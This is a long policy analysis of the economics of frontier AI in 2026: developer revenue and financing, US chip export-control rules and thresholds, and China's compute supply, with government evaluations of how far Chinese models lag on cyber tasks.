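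Revenue is even more concentrated than compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The figures for each company, over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic, come from press reports, which often cite unnamed people. Anthropic's figure is now easier to believe because the company has since stated a rate of $81 billion a year as of 31 October, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. No comparable accounts exist for OpenAI.

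The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. Such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and it paid partners at least $2.7 billion. Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's revenue would have been roughly a sixth lower.

Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, every company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the dedicated Chinese laboratories, was below $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. Those two American companies take 89% of revenue among AI start-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

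Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Based on the August total, that is about $10 billion a year, or less than $2 billion per firm. With a 50% margin and a one-year life, the formula implies that an average Chinese firm can spend about $0.9 billion on a generation, while OpenAI or Anthropic can spend about $26 billion. The real gap in spending power is smaller, because a group such as Alibaba can pay for models out of its other businesses. But the gap helps explain why Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

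A developer whose revenue doesn't yet cover its costs needs investors, and most private investment in AI goes to American companies. They received $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index 2026, as cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The previous year's index put private investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures leave out large amounts of government funding, which probably matters more in China, and of large companies' spending from their own profits, which would add mainly to the American total.

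A single deal can now raise an amount comparable to what whole countries invest. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026 and another $81.3 billion in November, in the largest share sale on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own listing but has put it off until at least 2027.

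### Korinek and Vipra on market structure

The standard account of where these economics lead comes from Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. The developer pays the large fixed cost once and serving each additional user costs little, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, where the fixed cost is lower and more firms can afford it.

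In their later paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra ask whether the fierce competition among the leading developers will last. Economies of scale and scope both push towards concentration. The economies of scope arise because one general model can write software, translate and answer customers, which spreads its cost over many markets. Korinek and Vipra worry that the market might tip, meaning that a small lead grows by itself until one firm has most of the customers. They also worry about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages, such as chips, cloud, models and the products built on them.

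The market hasn't tipped so far. OpenAI earned several times as much as Anthropic at the start of 2025, but by the middle of 2026 Anthropic was reportedly ahead, even allowing for Anthropic's more generous accounting. First place on Epoch's index has also changed hands often. Customers evidently switch when a better model appears, so a large user base doesn't protect a developer for long. But all these changes were among three companies, so they are evidence that the leaders can overtake each other and little evidence about whether an outsider can join them.

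The evidence for vertical integration is stronger. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and develop models that compete with it. Microsoft also does all three. When Anthropic listed, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and TSMC were among those who bought a further $26 billion of its shares, so its suppliers were financing their own customer. A developer in Paris or Toronto can rent from the same cloud providers, but it would have to attract the same few investors to get comparable terms.

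Concentration doesn't prove that the leaders can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a concentrated market may have efficient firms that won their customers fairly. Regulators need to determine whether that is the case before they break up a company. The question matters less to a European government, because three developers can compete hard on price and still all be subject to US government control.

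Economies of scale explain why there are few frontier developers, but not why those few are American. That depends on the investors, cloud companies and customers already in the United States, and on the feedback between revenue, compute and better models that Leicht describes. A country outside that loop would have to fund several generations of models before its own sales could pay for them.

### Whether the money could run out

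Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the spending can last. They call the frontier developers commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings, and argue that a loss of confidence could force some of them to close or, more probably, lead to takeovers. If they are right, the American lead may rest on a bubble, and countries that are behind may be able to catch up just by waiting.

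The amount of debt is worrying, and some of it doesn't appear as Anthropic's own borrowing. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, and Broadcom promises to cover lenders' losses. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion in October. In the same weeks, Meta sought up to $95 billion from shareholders, SpaceX agreed to lease $40 billion of equipment, and investors sold AI shares around the world, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

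Anthropic has also committed to buying compute for years ahead. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that, about $441 billion. A New York Times tally in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reaches $807 billion by including conditional agreements. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. Compute took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. At that share, spending $103 billion a year would require about $187 billion in annual revenue, more than double October's rate.

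Buying compute this far ahead is a bet on revenue growth, which has slowed. Revenue rose by about 140% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by about 45% between the second and third. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth rate by one year could bankrupt a company that does this.

Several facts make an early collapse less likely. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss is an accounting charge, recorded because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) worth more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. November's share sales bring its reserves to around $240 billion, a little over half of the commitments it can't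 cancel. Despite the October selloff, investors paid more than the planned price for its shares. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, puts the company's value after the first day at around $2 trillion.

Woodward and Rogoyski's description of borrowing far ahead of earnings fits the firms that finance chips better than it fits Anthropic. It fits the largest cloud companies least, since their own profits still pay for most of what they build. Woodward and Rogoyski also have thin evidence on how AI companies raise money, which they take from a collection of "AI bubble statistics" on a research website. OpenAI is the main unknown. A developer with weaker margins than Anthropic's and similar commitments would be in much greater danger, and outsiders can't check whether this describes OpenAI.

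If investors lost confidence, developers would suffer roughly in proportion to how much of their spending comes from investors. MiniMax and Z.ai, whose expenses are many times their revenue and who have no plans to make a profit in the foreseeable future, would run short of money first, as would any European developer in the same position. European data-centre builders, which depend on bank loans, would struggle once lenders turned cautious. Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI would have to cut research to pay for compute they had already ordered. Google could keep going on the profits of its other businesses.

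The most likely buyers of a failing American developer are also American, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own shares in an American developer, sell its models and have the cash. A crash would probably leave fewer frontier developers, still in the United States, with the cloud companies owning more of them. New models might then come out more slowly, which would make it easier for anyone who could still pay to catch up.

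A crash might also make training runs suddenly much cheaper for followers, because the owners of existing data centres would have to rent them out for whatever they could get. But private investors would be least willing to back a newcomer then, so the opportunity would go to large companies with cash and to governments that had already set money aside.

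## How United States chip export controls work

A developer with enough money to buy the best AI chips still needs a seller who may legally ship them. The US government decides who may do so, even when the seller is in Taiwan and the buyer is in Malaysia. It does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and anyone who sends one abroad or moves one between foreign countries may need government permission for that sale, called an export licence.

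### Why one government can control a world market

Making an AI chip involves companies in several countries, and most stages depend on a few companies that nobody could replace quickly. Nvidia and the other American designers use software that comes mainly from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC's factories in Taiwan need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come largely from American suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

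The United States can regulate the American companies in this chain directly. It reaches the foreign ones through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad with American technology. A chip made in a foreign factory with American software, or with equipment derived from American technology, is covered even if it never enters the United States. BIS bases its licence requirements on what the chip is and where it is going. TSMC uses American equipment to make the H100, so a Malaysian reseller who sends one to Shenzhen without a licence breaks American law, even if the chip is inside a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

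Foreign companies comply because BIS can cut them off from American suppliers by adding them to its Entity List. Others then need a licence to sell them American goods. A chip factory that lost American spare parts and software support would soon struggle to operate, which would hurt its owner more than losing any single customer.

BIS has extended these controls to more of the chip supply chain. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, most of which SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea, and more types of chipmaking machine. The United States has less direct control over lithography machines because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports under Dutch law. Washington has therefore had to negotiate with The Hague, which gives the Netherlands some bargaining power.

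### Total processing performance

BIS needs a number that separates chips for large AI models from ordinary ones. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so it counts as two operations. The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

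TPP of an H100 = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

With 8-bit numbers the H100 is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the result is the same. For chips whose results differ between number lengths, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia advertises twice the speed used here because it assumes the chip can skip zeros, a gain BIS doesn't count.

The main control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stay below 4,800. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19.5, more than three times the threshold.

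### The first controls, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for exporting advanced AI chips, and the machines to make them, to China. BIS feared that China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, according to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100 in AI arithmetic but had slower links to other chips, and sold it in China without a licence.

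BIS closed this gap a year later with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test of link speed and added performance density. It also set a lower band of controls, starting at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below that band:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
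| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | No |

The 2023 rule also covered more countries by extending the licence requirement to three of BIS's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. The groups include Vietnam and the Gulf states, and D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has also needed a licence wherever it is located, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates. A German subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore needs a licence to buy H100s, although its German competitors don't.

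### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, was the Biden administration's last major chip rule. Earlier rules had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from military users in particular countries. This one also limited how many chips friendly countries could buy, because BIS wanted to decide where anyone could build a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then made exceptions for three tiers of countries.

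The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, where BIS kept its presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Every other country was in the middle tier, with limits that BIS stated in TPP. Dividing by 15,840 converts them to H100e:

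| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | About 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025–27, with licences | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| The same country after security promises from its government | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to about 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
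| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

The country limit was low. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 already had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, twice what all the ordinary buyers in a middle-tier country could have received by the end of 2027. BIS expected its licensing policy to let these countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Approved companies, which had to pass security checks, could have more chips, but BIS set their limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need for the most advanced models. BIS did not restrict the sale of access to finished models over the internet. The American government was therefore planning for most countries to use frontier models without building them.

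The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, though BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. BIS applied a new foreign direct product rule to models, treating a data centre as a factory and the model as its product. If a French company had trained such a model in Paris on Nvidia chips, the model would have fallen under American export law. A company in the top tier could have used an exception for most destinations, on terms set by the US government.

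In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

### The H20 and H200

The Trump administration dropped the global rule and changed its policy on China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 there would require a licence. The H20 can do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but its memory is faster. Memory speed, which TPP doesn't measure, matters more when a chip is answering users' requests. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from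 the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

The next change concerned a much stronger chip, the H200. It has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on chips of the same performance at the same time. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes a wider shift in this period toward using export controls more for foreign policy and less purely for national security.

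The conditions on chip sales to China, set out in the Federal Register, protect supply for American buyers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the exporter must show that the sales won't take factory capacity away from chips for American users. No such condition protects buyers in allied countries. Because supply is nearly fixed in the short run, an H200 sold to China could mean one fewer for a European buyer, and these conditions would give BIS no reason to object.

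### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could often rent them in another country. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes Chinese companies renting time on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It cites a Reuters report that they were hurrying to reserve more before the US government acted.

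An interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, has restricted China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres since 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule, according to Stan (2026).

Under the data-centre test, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of this threshold to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which agrees with the formula (12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758).

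That many chips could still train a useful model. Running at a third of their top speed for a year, they would do about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1 but less than a tenth of the 10^26 line. The threshold therefore leaves enough computing power for research and smaller models, but not for a frontier training run.

BIS anticipated several ways of avoiding the test. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the test by splitting a large cluster between buildings. The test also applies when a company from another country rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. It covers chips that are already installed. An operator that later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February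 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case but hasn't said which factors it will consider (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

Chinese companies could apparently get around the test by renting 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would work for serving users but be of little use for one large training run, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes another provision that narrows this gap. BIS now says that its older controls already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing capacity. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they could expose operators who thought they were acting legally to liability.

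BIS also exempted computing that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts. Chinese shopping and social media companies can keep renting chips for that purpose, but not for any system that generates text, images, video or software.

BIS now requires licences for exports of advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end users are, because it thinks the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Diversion means that a chip goes to a legal buyer and then on to a forbidden one. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries to which exports now need licences, up from about 40. In the five new countries, exports to buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence if the exporter reports each month what it shipped, how many chips, to whom and for which end users.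 The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

The United Arab Emirates has had its own arrangement since July 2026, when BIS eased its controls. Most shipments still need a licence, which BIS presumes it will grant, but buyers on an approved list need none. Holland & Knight presents the licence requirement as new. Legal 500 treats it as a continuation of the July arrangement, which is probably the better reading, because the Emirates already needed licences under the 2023 rule. Under this arrangement the Emirates, which Washington is courting, gets large numbers of chips under licence, while Malaysia faces case-by-case review.

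The November rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and control on model parameters. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Washington therefore still has the legal power over foreign-made chips that it would need to restore the caps on friendly countries.

### What each regime meant for European buyers

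The European Union's members, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland are not in the groups that need a licence today, and none of them needed one in 2022 or 2023. The Diffusion Rule was the exception and would have divided the European Union. Its text in the Federal Register lists only ten of the 27 member states in the top tier: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Norway and the United Kingdom were also in the top tier, but Switzerland was not.

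Cyprus had the weakest position of the seventeen. It had been in the arms-embargo group until the State Department suspended that status for a year from October 2023. BIS adopted the change in *Conforming and Clarifying Changes to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024). If a suspension had lapsed, Cyprus would have dropped to the bottom tier with China.

| Period | Ten EU members, Norway, United Kingdom | Seventeen EU members, Switzerland |
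| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to January 2025 | No licence | No licence |
| Diffusion Rule as written, never enforced | No licence if the buyer certified compliance | Licence above 1,700 H100e a year per buyer, and a cap of about 50,000 per country |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No licence | No licence in practice |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No licence, but sellers must check a data centre's customers | The same |

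The tiers would also have divided the EU's internal market. The exception for the top tier depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Polish company with a data centre in Germany would not have qualified. Top-tier buyers had to promise not to rent companies outside the tier enough capacity to train a closed model using 10^26 operations, unless BIS agreed. A French cloud company could have rented such a cluster to a German developer, but would have needed BIS's approval to rent it to an Austrian one.

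The caps never took effect, so export controls explain very little of Europe's small share of the world's AI chips. That share fell to about 5% while European companies could buy as many chips as they could pay for and Nvidia could supply. Money, early orders and grid connections explain it better. Export controls are a much more important cause for China, which has needed licences throughout.

The November rule affects European data centres through their customers. A chip seller must find out whether a centre's customers are under Chinese ownership or control. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew of a forbidden use. Most European operators will pass easily, but they must now give information about their customers to get chips, and American law limits whom they may serve with chips they already own.

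A European company that wanted to replace Nvidia's chips with its own would still depend on US rules to get them made. Manufacturers such as TSMC now need a licence to supply certain advanced AI chips to any designer that BIS hasn't approved or authorised. According to Holland & Knight, only companies headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5 can qualify as authorised. These groups cover most of Europe but not Israel.

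### Whether the controls favour American cloud companies

Critics can argue that the controls push the world's data centres into American ownership. The Diffusion Rule would have let an approved company from the top tier place up to 7% of its computing power in any one middle-tier country. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so if approved it could have put 350,000 in Poland. Poland's ordinary buyers would have shared a cap of 50,000, and an approved Polish company would have had a cap of 100,000. A French or British cloud company could have applied for the same status as Google, but the 7% limit would have allowed it far fewer chips in each country because it owns far fewer.

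BIS acknowledged that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep the country's lead in AI. However, it barred approved American companies from placing more than half of their computing power outside the United States, which would have reduced their foreign business. It aimed to keep most of the computing power at home and the rest in places it trusted.

The November rule gives critics a simpler example. OVHcloud, a French company, now needs a licence to add advanced chips to its data centre in Singapore, while Amazon only needs its supplier to file a monthly report.

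Defenders argue that the controls target countries through which chips are diverted to China. The choice of countries supports this, because trade records already suggested that about $3 billion of servers reached China through Malaysia in 2024–25. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Megaspeed denies sending any to China. American cloud companies must also pass the data-centre test, so the exemption doesn't let them take over the Chinese customers that Malaysian operators lose. Nvidia, the largest American chip company, lobbied against the rule, so it did not see the rule as a favour.

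The risk of diversion explains which countries are on the list better than it explains which companies are exempt. An American parent company is easier to investigate and prosecute, which is a real reason to trust it more. But the exemption depends only on nationality, and a French or Japanese company could file the same monthly reports. Even the Diffusion Rule, with its caps, offered its best terms to companies from 18 other countries, while the November exemption covers only American companies.

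How much this matters will depend on how quickly BIS decides and which countries the Secretary of Commerce adds to the list. The American advantage will be small if BIS approves allied companies within weeks, but a delay of many months will hurt those companies, because buyers must order early to get chips at all. According to The Tech Portal, an earlier press report had Norway on the list. If Norway had stayed on it with the same exemption, an American company could have filled a Norwegian data centre with chips without a licence, while a Norwegian company would have had to apply for one.

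## China as a test of whether limited compute keeps a country behind

US export controls have barely affected Europe, but since October 2022 they have kept Chinese companies from freely buying the best chips. China has money, engineers and spare electricity, so it is the closest thing to a test of whether too little compute makes a country fall behind. The test is imperfect because Chinese companies make some chips themselves, import some legally, smuggle some and rent others abroad.

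### The chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in compute is far wider because Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's expected output equals 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

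Huawei's strongest Ascend chip of 2026 does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which can't buy ASML's best lithography machines. SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that 26% of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, against 90% at TSMC.

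For now, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stock to run out in 2026. Of this year's 1.5 million chips, about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

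To forecast what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch splits its gap with Nvidia into two factors that multiply:

compute gap = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026 the factors are 73 and 2.7, so Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times Huawei's. In 2028 they are 11 and 9, so it is about 100 times Huawei's. Chinese memory makers close most of their gap in those two years, but Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that Huawei still makes only about 1 million H100e in 2028.

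Epoch tested this forecast against assumptions generous to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. If China's memory industry grew faster than analysts expect, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei does slightly better on memory speed, which matters more for serving users, with a forecast 2028 output of 3.2% of Nvidia's. Huawei's share understates China's because other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, but they compete for the same scarce memory.

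Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, provides a physical check on these estimates. Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to measure its cooling equipment, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove and therefore how much power the chips could draw, and estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, its power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, from the Spanish news site Xataka, adds that the researchers compared their 286-megawatt estimate for the site's four densely cooled buildings with the capacity of its substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

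Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI. It also has less than Colossus 1 had in September 2024. Huawei has power for more chips than it can make, so electricity isn't the obstacle. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as the Chinese chips with the same electricity.

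### The chips China gets from abroad

Nvidia sold China almost $18 billion of H20 chips, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's launch in 2024 and April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence. Washington allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026, but Beijing then blocked imports at the border to protect its own chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

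Smugglers have probably supplied more than the H20 did. Epoch's median estimate through 2025, 660,000 H100e, would be about a third of all the compute in China. At the top of its range, 1.6 million, smuggled chips would be the majority. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reaches these figures from both ends of the trade:

- Where chips leave legal channels, the researchers added up indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. They reduced this for allegations that may be false and shipments that may have failed, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000.
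- Where chips reach buyers, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave 700,000.

The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but both rest on guesses. The researchers based the detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and they allow for anything from 10% to 80%. Two cases make up almost nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro. The other concerns chips apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, examined six months of government records and thinks the cases it found almost certainly understate the trade.

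Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 they rented the equivalent of about 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a fifth of all the compute available to them and a third of what they could use to train the most advanced models. Most of the overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants that Epoch tracks are in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

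CNBC reported that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, mainly to serve users, and had also asked about training. That is more than ten times the number of H100s that a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without triggering the November 2026 rule, so the deal would need Washington's approval.

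China's total compute is known only roughly. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all these sources and got 2.8 million H100e. Someone else at ChinaTalk got the same number by estimating how much compute China's AI services needed. The match is limited evidence, because the second estimate assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and a different assumption would have changed the result substantially. ChinaTalk's November figures imply a total of about 6 million. Chips inside China would account for about 3 million of the increase, more than three times Huawei's output for the whole year, so a change of method probably explains much of it. A forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the current total at 4.6 million and the total at the end of 2027 at 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит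 санкции США через облака*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Despite China's limited compute, its best models trail the American ones by only months on Epoch's index. Two government bodies have run their own tests, mostly of cyber skills. These skills matter for security, and developers can't easily tune a model to pass the tests when the tasks are private.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind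 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that the result doesn't show whether open models can match the unusually large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April 2026.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier on a combined measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI had found the same model five months behind on its short tasks.

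| Test | Follower | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, combined measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Kimi K3 seemed to have closed the gap in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in user votes on website coding. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The best models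 achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and K3 for none. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes call these results preliminary and don't convert the gap into months, and K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark. Still, K3 was about four months behind on Epoch's index and ahead of some American models in user votes. In a hard technical test, it could not do what the best American models did about half the time. The apparent size of the Chinese lag depends a good deal on how hard the test is.

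### Why a large compute gap can go with a small lag

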